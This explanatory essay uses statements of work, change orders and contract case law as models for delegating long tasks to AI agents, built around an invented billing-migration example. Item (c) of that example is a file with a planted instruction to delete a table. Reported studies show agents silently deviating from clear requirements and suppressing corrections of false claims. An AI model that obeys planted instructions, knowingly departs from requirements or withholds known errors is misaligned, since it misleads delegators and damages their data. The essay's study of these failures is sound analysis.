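# Change orders and statements of work as models for delegating long tasks to AI agents

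## How people commission work, and how tasks are handed to AI agents

Before a long job starts, the client and contractor usually write a statement of work, which sets out what the contractor will deliver, what the job excludes, the deadline, the price and how the client will judge the result. They often have to change these terms during the job, and do so by signing a change order, a written amendment to the scope, price or schedule. Construction firms, software contractors and consultants have used these documents for decades.

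People now also hand long jobs to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a file system, a browser or a code runner. The delegator (the person, organisation or AI agent that hands over a task and judges the result) has the same problems as any other client. The job turns out to differ from its description, or the delegator wants something else by the time it is half done. Change orders and statements of work are an obvious place to look for help. How well they work for AI agents depends on what they do for human clients and contractors, and on what changes when the contractor is a program.

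### The documents

A client who commissions a large job usually signs several documents. A master agreement sets the terms for the whole relationship, such as confidentiality, ownership of the results, liability, insurance, how either side can end the arrangement, and where disputes are settled. For each job, the parties then sign a separate statement of work and attach specifications with the technical detail (drawings, materials, data formats, required speeds). They also agree on a change procedure, most often in the master agreement, that sets out who may alter the job, in what form, and how the price and schedule change as a result. Separating the documents this way reduces negotiation. Two companies that work together for five years negotiate liability once, and after that a new job may need only a few pages.

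The names of these documents vary by trade. Many American building projects use the standard forms of the American Institute of Architects (AIA). When the owner has the design finished before hiring a builder, the usual pair is A101 (the agreement between owner and contractor) and A201 (the general conditions), according to *What is a Construction Change Order and How Do You Use It?*, a guide from AIA Contract Documents. A201 contains the change procedure, and a signed change order becomes one of the contract documents. Software firms and consultants more often sign a master services agreement and then a series of statements of work. US federal agencies do something similar when they sign an indefinite-delivery contract and then place task orders under it.

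### Three ways of paying

Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor quotes a sum, keeps what is left after costs and covers any shortfall. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for materials and for hours at agreed rates, so the client bears the risk that the job takes longer than expected.

Target cost with shared savings lies between the two. The parties estimate what the job should cost, agree a fee, and agree how to split any difference between the estimate and the actual cost:

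payment = actual cost + fee + contractor's share × (target cost − actual cost)

Suppose the target cost is $100,000, the fee is $8,000, and the contractor's share of any saving or overrun is half. If the job costs $90,000, the client pays $103,000, which is $5,000 less than it would have paid at the target, and the contractor earns $13,000. If the job costs $120,000, the client pays $118,000 and the contractor loses $2,000. The parties can add a ceiling price, above which the contractor bears all further costs.

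The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's rulebook for purchasing, gives a fair idea of when each way of paying makes sense. In its revised part on contract types, *FAR Overhaul*, fixed price is the default. It suits work with clearly defined specifications, where the official can establish a reasonable price at the outset. Where no reasonable basis for a firm price exists, officials should consider other types, but they should avoid staying on time and materials once experience allows firmer pricing. The rules forbid one arrangement outright, cost plus a percentage of cost, under which a contractor's profit would grow with every dollar it spent. (The choice of payment type also affects what a later change costs, and who pays for it.)

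### How the trades differ

Architects and engineers draw most of a building before construction starts. The drawings make a fixed price possible and give both sides a reference when they disagree about whether work is new. Changes still happen. AIA Contract Documents lists common causes of change orders, including owners who change their minds, underground obstructions, late shipments and substituted products, and says mistakes are not the primary cause. Architects do not guarantee perfect documents, it says, but they owe reasonable care. The same guide says projects generally have fewer change orders when the builder joins while the design can still change, but it gives no figures.

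In software, design and building overlap much more. A client often finds out what it needs by using an early version, and a programmer finds out what the old system does by trying to replace it. Many firms therefore sign a small statement of work for a first phase and price the next one when they know more. Federal purchasing uses a similar, formal arrangement for repeat production and services. The parties fix a price for the longest initial period for which they can negotiate a fair one, then reset it at stated times.

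Consultants often sell work that nobody can specify by its result. A client can ask for twelve weeks of two analysts' time, or for advice on whether to enter a market, but cannot write a test for whether the advice is good. Government buyers are wary of paying for effort. *FAR Overhaul* requires the head of an agency to approve a written justification for large contracts that fix a price for a level of effort, just as for large contracts without a fixed price. The threshold is $10 million at most agencies and $100 million at the Department of Defense. Research and development contracts are exempt. The exemption makes sense because research is the standard example of work whose outcome the buyer cannot describe in advance. People are now handing research to AI agents too.

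### What an AI agent receives

An AI agent starts with much less paperwork. The delegator types a prompt of a few lines to a few pages describing the task. Many delegators also keep files of standing instructions in the agent's working folder, such as house style, commands to run and folders never to touch, and the agent reads these at the start of every job. Someone sets permissions for which files, systems and websites the agent can reach and which actions need a person's approval first. There may also be a spending limit. Programming work often includes tests, which are small programs that check the result automatically.

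These pieces match the contractor's documents fairly well. Roughly, the standing files serve as the master agreement, the prompt as the statement of work, and the tests as the acceptance criteria, which are the conditions, set in advance, under which the client must treat the work as done. Permissions have no close equivalent, because they can prevent an agent from opening the wrong file, whereas a contract clause lets the client sue a contractor who has already opened it. There is usually no change procedure either, so the delegator just sends another message, and the agent has to work out whether it clarifies, enlarges or replaces the job.

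Most users of AI agents pay by default on something like a time-and-materials basis, which federal buyers must justify using. Sellers commonly charge for tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, whether or not the job succeeds. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the company's list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

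*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes that the final specification of a delegated task should define roles, resource limits, how often the agent reports progress, and which certificates of ability it needs before it gets the job. The framework distinguishes "atomic execution", in which an agent follows strict specifications for a narrow task, from open-ended delegation, in which it may split up the objective and pursue its own goals along the way. Of the task features it describes as relevant to delegation, three matter a good deal for anything like a contract: how easily the delegator can verify the result, whether the effects can be undone, and how far success is a matter of taste. For short, predictable, low-stakes tasks, the framework would let delegators skip these requirements, because the overhead of negotiating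 and checking could exceed the task's value.

### How long the tasks are

Whether formality is worthwhile therefore depends partly on the length of the tasks. The best evidence on real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), which tracks the coding agents used by the company's own researchers. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of task, with agents succeeding alone in 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for inference systems (the software that runs a finished model), according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

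OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. TechRadar also reports the finding that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. In September, OpenAI claimed that its system could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days; Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that this was under human direction.

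Benchmarks give a more favorable picture. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes a "50% time horizon", which Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of solving. In METR's first analysis, published in March 2025, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Among more recent models, it has doubled roughly every four months. Fithian recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

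A more basic problem is that the test tasks are tidier than real ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the differences: software scores every task automatically, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom tight, and few tasks penalize mistakes. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks agents can complete in real work are far shorter than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening.

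The internal figures are the better guide for commissioning work because they come from jobs that somebody wanted done. They suggest that tasks of a few hours are ordinary and that tasks lasting days are at the upper end of the range. They also imply that the agent still needs a person on most of OpenAI's own tasks of two to eight hours, so anyone who delegates an afternoon's work should expect to be involved again before it is finished.

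### Why the instructions are always incomplete

A contract is incomplete if it lacks a rule for some situation that may arise, and practically every contract for a long job is. Nobody foresees everything. AIA Contract Documents gives the example of a foundation crew that digs up an abandoned utility line which appears nowhere in the contract documents. Even what people can foresee costs time to write down, and some of what they care about, such as good judgement, resists any wording that a third party could check. (Economists have built a theory on these facts, which bears on whether a contract is the right model for an AI agent at all.)

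Prompts have the same gaps for the same reasons. One of METR's test tasks asks for software that matches payments across time zones and currencies. Marcus reports in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the task took human experts 23 hours and 37 minutes on average and that its specification runs to 3,000 words. Few people write that much before they hand over a day's work. Tomašev and colleagues add that an experienced person may leave things out because they wrongly assume the other side already knows them. An AI agent may make this worse, since models tend to follow instructions and please their users, and may be reluctant to challenge a request. Even a perfect description can go out of date, because the delegator may change the objective or add constraints while the agent is working.

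### A running example

In this invented case, a firm wants to move 40,000 customer records from its old billing system to a new one over a weekend, so that it can send Monday's bills from the new system. On Friday evening, a manager gives the job to an AI agent in a one-paragraph prompt. The agent has access to both systems, a spending limit of $600 and a reconciliation test, which compares the records in the two systems and reports any mismatch.

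(a) The agent finds that 3,000 of the records hold amounts in two currencies. The manager's prompt contains nothing about currencies.

(b) The manager writes, "also move the archived invoices", and mentions neither the spending limit nor the deadline.

(c) In a file it imported from the old system, the agent finds a note with an instruction to delete the old table. The manager did not write the note.

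(d) Late on Sunday every test passes. On Monday 200 customers receive wrong bills.

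## What a statement of work fixes, and who answers for a wrong specification

The manager's one-paragraph prompt in the billing example describes what the agent should deliver. A contractor would also want to know what the job excludes, which assumptions the price and deadline depend on, and what the client has to supply or decide. Together with the deliverables, these make up the scope.

### The parts of a scope

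Deliverables are the things the contractor hands over. In the billing example, they might be 40,000 records in the new system and a report from the reconciliation test. Exclusions name related work that a reader could reasonably take to be part of the job. They are useful even though the contractor owes only the listed deliverables, because the list can be ambiguous. For example, "customer records" might or might not include the invoices attached to them. If the manager's prompt had excluded archived invoices, the later message asking for them would clearly have added new work.

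Assumptions are what the parties take to be true, without checking, when they agree a price, such as "All amounts are in one currency." If the statement of work contains that sentence, the 3,000 records in two currencies give the contractor grounds to reopen the price and schedule. Otherwise, the two sides argue about who should have known about the second currency.

The client's duties matter most when the contractor works inside the client's organisation. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), a law firm's guide to hiring companies that install AI agents, lists typical duties the contractor depends on: approving recommendations, giving access to systems and data, making experts available, taking part in tests and settling questions of policy. The guide recommends describing them precisely enough that the parties can later tell who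 caused a missed target. A client's failure to perform a duty shouldn't automatically excuse the contractor, who should still have to report it promptly, carry on with any work it doesn't affect, and show that it caused the problem.

The same guide advises starting the scope from the business process the client wants to improve, because a company can receive working agents and get no value from them. The billing agent, for example, passes every test, but some of Monday's bills are still wrong.

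### Method, result or effort

A client can describe the work itself in three ways. A design specification prescribes the method. A performance specification states the result and leaves the method to the contractor. A level-of-effort term fixes only how much work the contractor will put in. These invented examples show each of them in three trades:

| | Construction | Software | Consulting |
|---|---|---|---|
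| Design specification | Lay 200 mm of this grade of concrete over this steel mesh | Store the records in these tables and sort them with this algorithm | Interview these 30 customers with this questionnaire |
| Performance specification | Build a floor that carries five tonnes per square metre | Return any record within 200 milliseconds with 1,000 users online | Forecast next year's sales to within 5% |
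| Level of effort | Two surveyors for ten days | Three programmers for four months | Two analysts for twelve weeks |

The choice shifts risk between the client and the contractor. If the builder lays exactly the concrete in the drawing and the floor cracks, the builder will blame the drawing. That excuse is much weaker if the builder promised that the floor would hold five tonnes. Under a level-of-effort term, the client pays for the analysts' twelve weeks whether or not they find anything. Mayer Brown calls this an "assist" deal and contrasts it with a "deliver" deal, in which the contractor commits to a defined result for a fixed or milestone price.

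Real contracts usually specify both methods and results. *Spearin and Thorn* (Vella, Dracoulis and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of American and English construction law, reports that US courts now treat most specifications as hybrids. A judge then has to decide which parts of the document prescribed a method.

Instructions for AI agents are hybrids too. *InfraDev* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build the software that AI systems run on. Its prompts state what a change must do but not how to do it. Each prompt also includes an "interface contract" that lists the exact names, function signatures and settings the tests will call. *Skeleton Coding* (2026) compares specifications that range from describing only behavior, as written rules or tests, to fixing the program's whole structure, including every module and function signature, and leaving the agent to fill in the function bodies.

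Developers often prescribe the method. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), one described telling the agent which of several approaches is correct and asking it to follow the company's coding practices. Another complained that a high-level plan produces high-level code. Prescribing the method is sensible if the developer knows the better one, but a wrong method is then the developer's choice rather than the agent's.

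### When the client's plans are wrong

The leading American case on who answers for a wrong specification is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Spearin* (1918). Spearin, a contractor, had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800, following the government's plans. A six-foot sewer crossed the site. The plans required him to move a section of it and prescribed the new section's dimensions, material and position. Spearin complied, and the government accepted the work. About a year later, heavy rain fell at high tide, the new section burst, and water flooded the excavation.

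The cause was a dam, at least five feet high, in a larger sewer that joined this one outside Spearin's working area. None of the plans showed the dam, and the officials in charge of the contract didn't know about it. They did know that the sewers had overflowed in earlier years, but nobody had told Spearin about the overflows. Restoring the sewer would have cost an estimated $3,875. Spearin refused to resume work unless the government accepted responsibility for the damage and either made the sewers safe or took on the risk of another flood. After fifteen months of investigation and letters, the government annulled the contract.

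The U.S. Supreme Court started from the rule that a contractor who agrees to do something possible for a fixed sum gets no extra money if the work proves harder than expected. But a contractor who has to build to the owner's plans isn't responsible for defects in those plans. By prescribing the sewer, the government had implicitly warranted that a sewer built that way would be adequate. The court held that clauses requiring Spearin to inspect the site, check the plans and take responsibility for the work until acceptance didn't shift the risk of defective plans to him, since a duty to check plans doesn't include judging whether they will achieve their purpose. It upheld his judgment of $141,180.86, covering $60,000 in lost profit and the $81,180.86 he had spent beyond what the government had paid him.

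The court also remarked that Spearin might have borne the risk of inadequate sewers if the contract had not included instructions for moving one. So the government took on this risk by including them.

An owner who prescribes a method can be responsible for it even when the contract also requires a result. In *Passaic Valley Sewerage Com'rs v. Tierney*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1924, the contract limited how much a pipeline could leak and also prescribed how to seal the joints and support the pipes. The contractor, Tierney, repeatedly warned that the prescribed method was inadequate. The court found that the owner had implicitly warranted that the method, properly carried out, would keep leakage within the limit.

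### When the contractor has promised a result

The UK Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017). Højgaard had agreed to design, make and install the foundations for two offshore wind farms in the Solway Firth. In its technical requirements, E.ON told Højgaard to follow J101, an international standard from an independent certification agency. A value in one of J101's formulas was wrong by a factor of about ten, so engineers who used the formula greatly overestimated the foundations' strength. The foundations started to fail soon after completion, and the repairs cost €26.25 million.

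Højgaard had used due skill and care and had complied with J101, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2017) notes. But another paragraph of the requirements called for a design that would ensure a twenty-year lifetime. The High Court held Højgaard liable under that paragraph, but the Court of Appeal thought it conflicted with the duty to follow J101 and gave J101 priority. The UK Supreme Court unanimously restored liability. It saw no need to choose between the two terms, because the requirements were expressly a minimum and made Højgaard responsible for finding where the design had to be stricter. More generally, it held that a contractor who agrees both to follow a design and to meet certain criteria can be expected to bear the risk that the design can't meet them.

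English courts had long leaned this way. Vella and colleagues describe *Thorn v London* (1876), in which a contractor followed the client's defective specifications for the foundations of a bridge and sued for the extra cost. The House of Lords refused to imply any warranty that the bridge could be built as specified. Vella and colleagues concede that the rule can look unfair, but they justify it on the ground that the contractor had a chance to examine the client's design beforehand and decide whether it would work.

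One court could have reached both Supreme Court decisions without contradicting itself, because Spearin designed nothing and promised no particular performance from the sewer, while Højgaard did the design and accepted the twenty-year term. The real disagreement is between the decisions on Tierney's pipeline and Højgaard's foundations. Both contracts prescribed a method and required a result, but the American court based its decision on the client's responsibility for the method, and the British court based its on the required result.

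### An agent that follows a mistaken instruction

Suppose the manager in the billing example had also written, "convert everything to euros at the rates in the finance folder", and the folder held last year's rates. The agent would produce wrong bills by following the instruction exactly.

Under the American rule, the manager chose the rates and so is responsible for them. The agent did its job, and the manager pays for correcting the records as a new job. Under the English rule, the outcome depends on whether the agent had also accepted a result, such as correct bills on Monday. If it had, it failed, however faithfully it used the folder. The agent has no money of its own, so neither rule settles who bears the loss. But the rules affect how the manager should grade the run and whether the agent should have checked the rates before using them.

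The usual justification for the English rule fits an agent badly in one respect. A construction firm that studies a client's design can raise its price or turn down the job, but an agent starts within seconds on whatever terms it receives. An agent can check details quickly, for example by comparing the date on a file with the calendar, but this helps only if it acts on what it finds.

Several experiments suggest that it often wouldn't. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) tested five code models on 538 small, buggy Python programs. A model received a correct diagnosis written by a person, a plausible but wrong one, or none. Correct diagnoses led to the most repairs. The open-source models did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none. Yet when asked separately whether the wrong diagnosis identified the real cause, the models overwhelmingly answered that it didn't.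 More reasoning didn't help in a follow-up with 100 of the problems.

Jaiswal and colleagues also claim that the damage from following bad instructions often can't be undone. This claim is less convincing because they tested recovery only on programs that a model had already made worse, and these may have been harder to repair from the start.

The same thing happens outside programming. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presented 300 false claims to eight models, first on their own and then inside a routine task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims on their own and 10% inside a task. Qwen3.5-Plus, the least affected model, went from 99% to 80%. The tasks included an instruction discouraging unsolicited comments, and the researchers tried up to ten versions per claim, so a single ordinary request might suppress fewer corrections than these figures imply. Someone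 writing a scope might naturally include a similar instruction, such as "Do only what I ask", to keep an agent on task, but it may also keep the agent from mentioning that the request rests on a mistake.

Sometimes the mistake is in an assumption behind the whole job. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 tasks based on outdated bug reports, where the code needed no change. The agents proposed unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling agents to reproduce the bug first, much like a clause requiring a builder to inspect the site, helped somewhat. But agents given that instruction also tended to do nothing when a bug was only partly fixed.

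The American rule protects only a contractor who followed the plans, and an agent may not have followed them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real programming sessions, attributes about 15% of the episodes of divergence between agents and developers to ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent instructions, and 36% to agents failing to follow clear ones. The 36% probably includes some cases with other causes, because it is a residual category. An agent may even depart from an instruction knowingly. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) studies cases in which an agent considers an option that meets a requirement but then commits to one that doesn't, relying on a premise that the task description doesn't support. A delegator therefore needs a record of what the agent did before blaming the specification.

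For instructions about method, the American rule still seems the better starting point, because the delegator wrote the instruction and usually knows more about its purpose. Mayer Brown's suggestion to align responsibility with control also supports it. But if the delegator relies on this rule alone, the agent will faithfully carry out many mistaken instructions. Two precautions look worthwhile. The delegator can write down the intended result beside the method and tell the agent to stop if they conflict. The delegator can also ask for a check of the instructions as a separate task before the work starts, since the models in Jaiswal and colleagues' experiment recognised bad advice when judging it was the whole task. None of these studies tested either precaution on long jobs.

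### Contract forms for agents

Google's *Agents Companion* (2025), a guide for developers published in February 2025, proposed "contract adhering agents" for complex, high-stakes tasks. It argued that developers commonly define an agent by a goal, some instructions, a set of tools and a few examples, and that this leaves too much unspecified. Its proposed contract has seven fields, which the billing job could fill like this:

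| Field | Required? | Billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | Yes | Move 40,000 customer records to the new billing system |
| Deliverables and specifications | Yes | All records in the new system, with no mismatches in the reconciliation test |
| Scope | No | Current customer records only; archived invoices excluded |
| Expected cost | Yes | $600 |
| Expected duration | Yes | Friday evening to Sunday night |
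| Input sources | No | The old billing system and the finance folder |
| Reporting and feedback | Yes | A message to the manager every four hours |

Oddly, the scope field is optional. It is also where exclusions go, so a developer can complete every required field without setting any limits on the agent's work. There are no fields for assumptions or the client's duties, although the list of input sources covers a small part of those duties.

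The *Agents Companion* allows for negotiation through four further optional fields, which let the agent report that something is underspecified, that the cost is too high, that it sees a risk, or that it needs more information. The agent can raise these problems when it receives the contract and then at intervals the contract sets, including after work has begun. But the proposal has no procedure for amendment. It doesn't specify who approves a revised contract, how cost and duration change with it, or what happens to work already done. The four fields also carry messages only from the agent to the client, so there is no field for the manager's request to add the archived invoices.

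Tomašev and colleagues want contracts to protect the agent's side as well as the delegator's. They call for clauses that provide compensation if the delegator cancels and allow renegotiation when outside events disrupt the plan, but they don't draft them.

Other proposals focus on making the terms precise enough for software to check. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes inputs, outputs, a minimum quality and a weighted list of success criteria. In its example, an agent that reviews code must correctly identify 80% of the issues. This is a performance specification, and it is usable only if someone knows how many issues the code contains.

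*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) writes a contract as a set of five parts:

b = (C, I, A, V, G)

C is the context, including the caller's authority and the evidence the agent must consult. I is the kind of request the contract covers, A is the set of acceptable outcomes, V is the procedure for grading a run, and G is the set of limits on the agent's operation. Two design choices address problems that the *Agents Companion* leaves open. The acceptable outcomes can include declining to answer and passing the matter to someone else, so an agent that stops because the exchange rates look old can still fulfil its contract. When limits change more often than the task, developers can keep them in a separate document with its own version number, much as companies keep a master agreement apart from their statements of work.

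### An experiment with explicit contracts

It isn't obvious that any of this improves on a good prompt. Schmalbach (2026) tested this in a small controlled experiment, reported in *Software Delegation Contracts*. The experiment used a 600-line program written for the purpose and ten tasks, two each of fixing failing tests, correcting validation errors, writing missing tests, tidying code and updating documentation. In one task, the program rejected email addresses that contained a plus sign.

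Agents received each task in one of two main forms. The baseline was a decent prompt like one a competent colleague would write. The contract put the same task information under headings for the objective, what to leave alone, which files and commands the agent could use, the expected tests, the evidence to return and the acceptance criteria. Two Claude models did the work, Sonnet 4.6 and the weaker Haiku 4.5. The 64 runs consisted of 30 matched pairs and four extra runs that used a contract with a stricter report template. Hidden checks tested the results, and three model reviewers scored each piece of work without knowing which form the agent had received.

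All 64 runs passed the hidden checks, and no agent touched a file outside its task, so the contract had no room to improve correctness. It did improve the evidence returned with the work. The average score for sufficient evidence rose from 3.90 to 4.73 on a five-point scale, with a gain in 22 of the 30 pairs and a loss in none. The share of reports that listed the changed files with reasons rose from 7% to 93%, and the share that stated known limitations rose from zero to 80%. No agent in the 60 main runs wrote a section on remaining risks, but agents did in all four runs where the stricter template required one.

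Agents used 13% more tokens with a contract and took 38% longer. The gain in evidence was larger for Haiku (1.00 points) than for Sonnet (0.75), which fits Schmalbach's suggestion that stronger models already write better reports unprompted. Scores for staying within scope fell slightly, from 5.00 to 4.87, apparently because some reviewers thought the extra tests prompted by contracts exceeded what the task required. That difference came from only four pairs and could easily be chance.

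These results don't show that contracts work in general. The contract explicitly asked for evidence and the baseline prompt didn't, so it isn't surprising that agents given the contract returned more of it. Adding one sentence to the baseline prompt, asking for changed files, test results and known limitations, might have done as well, but the experiment didn't test this. The reviewers were also models from the same family as the agents. Schmalbach, the sole author, discloses that an AI assistant from that family built the tasks, ran the study and drafted the paper according to his written design. No person scored the work, so it is unclear whether the better reports would save a human reviewer any time.

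The tasks were also much shorter than the jobs for which people write statements of work, which last days or months. Runs averaged 33 seconds without a contract and 45 seconds with one. No instruction was deliberately wrong, and nobody changed the requirements during a run.

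## The kinds of change: agreed, ordered, minor, informal and too large

A job can change in five ways after it has begun. In a change order, the client and contractor agree on the new work, its price and its timing. In a change directive, the client orders the work before they have agreed on those terms. A minor change is an instruction too slight to affect price or timing. A constructive change is an instruction that enlarges the job without anyone calling it a change. A cardinal change is so large that it turns the work into a different job. The kind of change determines whether the contractor has to carry on and whether the client owes more money.

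None of this applies if the contract already required the work. For example, an owner who tells a builder to hang the doors shown in the drawings hasn't changed the work.

US federal buyers use "change order" for an order that the government signs alone, which builders would call a directive. Federal buyers call an agreed change a supplemental agreement.

### Agreed changes

Article 7 of the AIA's *General Conditions of the Contract for Construction* (2017), the A201 form, defines a change order as a document that the architect prepares and the owner, contractor and architect sign. They have to agree on the change in the work and any adjustment to the price or schedule. The price can go down if the owner drops part of the work.

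Here is an invented example, using the steps in the guide from AIA Contract Documents. A builder is putting up a small office for $900,000, and the owner decides to add a side door. On the owner's behalf, the architect sends the builder a proposal request, which describes the door and identifies the drawings it affects. (A builder can also start the process, for instance if the architect's answer to a question seems to add work.)

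The builder asks for $18,000 and six more days, and supports the request with quotes from subcontractors and a revised schedule. The architect checks whether the contract already required any of this work, whether the quantities and costs are reasonable, whether the builder has counted any overhead twice, and whether the door delays the finish date. The architect finds that the drawings already included $1,500 of the wiring, that the builder charged $500 of site supervision twice, and that the crew can do other work on two of the six days. The architect puts these objections in writing and the builder accepts them.

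The architect prepares a change order for $16,000 and four days, which lists the affected drawings and every attachment with its date. All three sign it, and the contract price becomes $916,000. The builder signs a matching change with the subcontractor if one will fit the door.

The guide advises writing a change order for a reader who wasn't part of the conversation. This seems even more useful with AI agents, because a second agent may take over halfway through and will have only what the first one wrote down.

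### Orders before agreement

A change directive lets the owner order work before the two sides have agreed on cost, time or both, and the contractor must proceed promptly. Owners use one when they can't wait for a price, such as when a foundation crew finds an abandoned utility line and has to stop until someone decides what to do.

AIA Contract Documents' *Instructions* for the standard directive, form G714, explain how the price is set in the meantime. The directive proposes a method, such as a lump sum, a price per unit, or actual cost plus a fee. If the contractor rejects it, the work still continues and a fallback method in A201 applies automatically. The architect then calculates the price adjustment from reasonable costs and savings, plus overhead and profit, and the contractor must keep itemised accounts.

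Suppose the owner offers $10,000 for rerouting the utility line and the contractor wants $16,000. The contractor reroutes it anyway and can bill the undisputed $10,000 while they argue about the other $6,000. Once they agree on a price, the architect records it in an ordinary change order. If they never agree, the dispute becomes a formal claim.

The US government has a similar power over its builders. The standard clause for larger fixed-price construction contracts, FAR's *52.243-4 Changes* (2007), lets the official in charge of the contract order changes at any time to the specifications, the method of work or the property the government supplies. The official may also order the contractor to speed up. The changes must stay "within the general scope of the contract".

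A federal contractor normally has to keep working while the price of a change is unsettled. The Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 43 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025), which contains a rewrite of the federal rules on contract changes, makes an exception for contracts that reimburse the contractor's costs up to a limit. The contractor doesn't have to incur costs beyond that limit, even after an order to change the work.

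That exception suits an AI agent with a spending limit. The manager in the billing example can order more work at any time, but the order alone shouldn't raise the $600 limit. Otherwise any message that enlarged the job would also authorise the agent to spend more, by an amount nobody had considered.

### Minor changes

An architect alone can order a minor change in writing, without the three signatures a change order needs, if the change is consistent with the intent of the contract documents and affects neither price nor time. Moving a light switch 20 centimetres before anyone has wired it would normally qualify.

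The architect may not know what the change will cost, though. For example, the electrician might already have cut the panels. Faegre Drinker's *Changes in Article 7 of AIA Document A201-2017*, a law firm's note for contractors, explains that under A201 a contractor who believes a supposedly minor change will affect price or time must notify the architect and not carry it out. A contractor who goes ahead without giving notice gives up any claim to more money or time.

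The architect makes the first guess about whether a change is minor, and the contractor, who knows more about the work, has to correct that guess if it's wrong. A delegator who types a quick request to an AI agent is in much the same position, since they usually can't tell how much work the request involves. The agent can often find out by counting the files or records it would have to handle. Under the A201 rule, it would have to report a large number before starting.

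### Informal changes

Clients often enlarge a job without issuing a formal order, by answering a question, interpreting an ambiguous drawing or mentioning something on a site visit. Under the FAR clause, any written or oral order from the official in charge that causes a change, including an "instruction, interpretation, or determination", counts as a formal change order if the contractor gives written notice. The notice must state the date, circumstances and source of the order, and that the contractor regards it as a change. Without that notice, the official's remarks don't entitle the contractor to anything under the clause.

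Under the rules in the Department of Energy text, the government can answer a contractor's report of such a change in three ways. It can confirm the change, direct how the work should continue and plan the funding; it can withdraw the instruction; or it can reply that no change has occurred. Each answer leaves a written record of what the parties thought the job was, even if they disagree.

When a contractor claims a constructive change, courts ask whether the contractor did work beyond the contract's requirements and whether the client ordered that work, expressly or by implication. ConsensusDocs (2020), which publishes standard construction contracts, describes a contract that required one year of engineering support. An official ordered three years, so the contractor could recover the cost of the extra two. The client can also cause a constructive change by waiving a clear requirement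 and later making the contractor redo the work to meet it.

Whether the client ordered the work can be harder to determine. In *U.S. Aeroteam, Inc. v. United States* (2022), Aeroteam had agreed to a fixed price for building trailers that move aircraft engines. Its supplier charged $20,300 for each running gear, the assembly that lets a trailer roll, brake and steer, and then raised the price. Aeroteam proposed making the part itself, and the Air Force official replied that this was acceptable. Making the part cost more than Aeroteam had expected, and the company asked for about $5.4 million extra across two contracts.

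The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit rejected Aeroteam's claim, in a decision that doesn't bind later courts, because Aeroteam had chosen to make the part and approval alone isn't an order. The court also corrected the lower court's suggestion that a contractor must prove the government authorised a higher price, since an order to do extra work is enough.

This distinction is useful for AI agents because they often make proposals. An agent might write, "Shall I also tidy up the customer notes?" and the manager might reply, "Sure." The manager has approved the tidying but didn't ask for it, and probably hasn't considered its cost. On the court's reasoning, the reply wouldn't entitle the agent to a bigger budget. An agent that wants one should include the cost in the proposal, so that the manager approves the work and the cost together.

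### Changes that are too large

A client can order changes only within the general scope of the contract. A change beyond that scope, called a cardinal change, is a breach of contract. The contractor can claim damages for it, whereas the parties price an ordinary variation under the contract's procedure.

The leading test, from the U.S. Court of Claims' *Air-A-Plane Corporation v. United States* (1969), is whether the contractor ends up doing "essentially the same work" as the parties bargained for. Air-A-Plane had agreed to make more than 1,100 smoke generators for the Army for about $607,000. The Army then made many changes, roughly 1,000 by the company's count. The first change alone deleted 41 drawings and told the company to hold off buying materials for the parts in 126 others. An appeals board found that the contract had taken on the character of a design or development contract, but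 refused to add to the roughly $85,000 the company had already received for the changes.

The court declined to set a number above which changes become cardinal. It sent the case to trial and asked for evidence on how many parts had changed, how the changes affected the other parts, when the Army ordered them, how much design work the company had to do, and how the new cost compared with the old. It also held that Air-A-Plane hadn't lost its claim by first asking for a price adjustment. Without that request, the company might have been left with no remedy if the court had decided that the changes weren't cardinal.

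A cardinal change doesn't have to alter the final product. In *Edward R. Marden Corporation v. the United States* (U.S. Court of Claims, 1971), a builder had contracted to put up an aircraft hangar and other structures for about $2 million. While the crew was erecting the fourth of the hangar's 12 concrete arches, each weighing over 100 tons, the whole structure collapsed and killed two men. The builder blamed defective specifications and claimed $3.7 million for clearing the site and rebuilding. An appeals board had already held the builder responsible for the collapse.

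Without deciding who was right about the collapse, the court held that the rebuilding was a cardinal change if the builder's account was true. The second hangar was presumably identical to the first, but the court considered the whole undertaking, and rebuilding had cost almost twice the original price.

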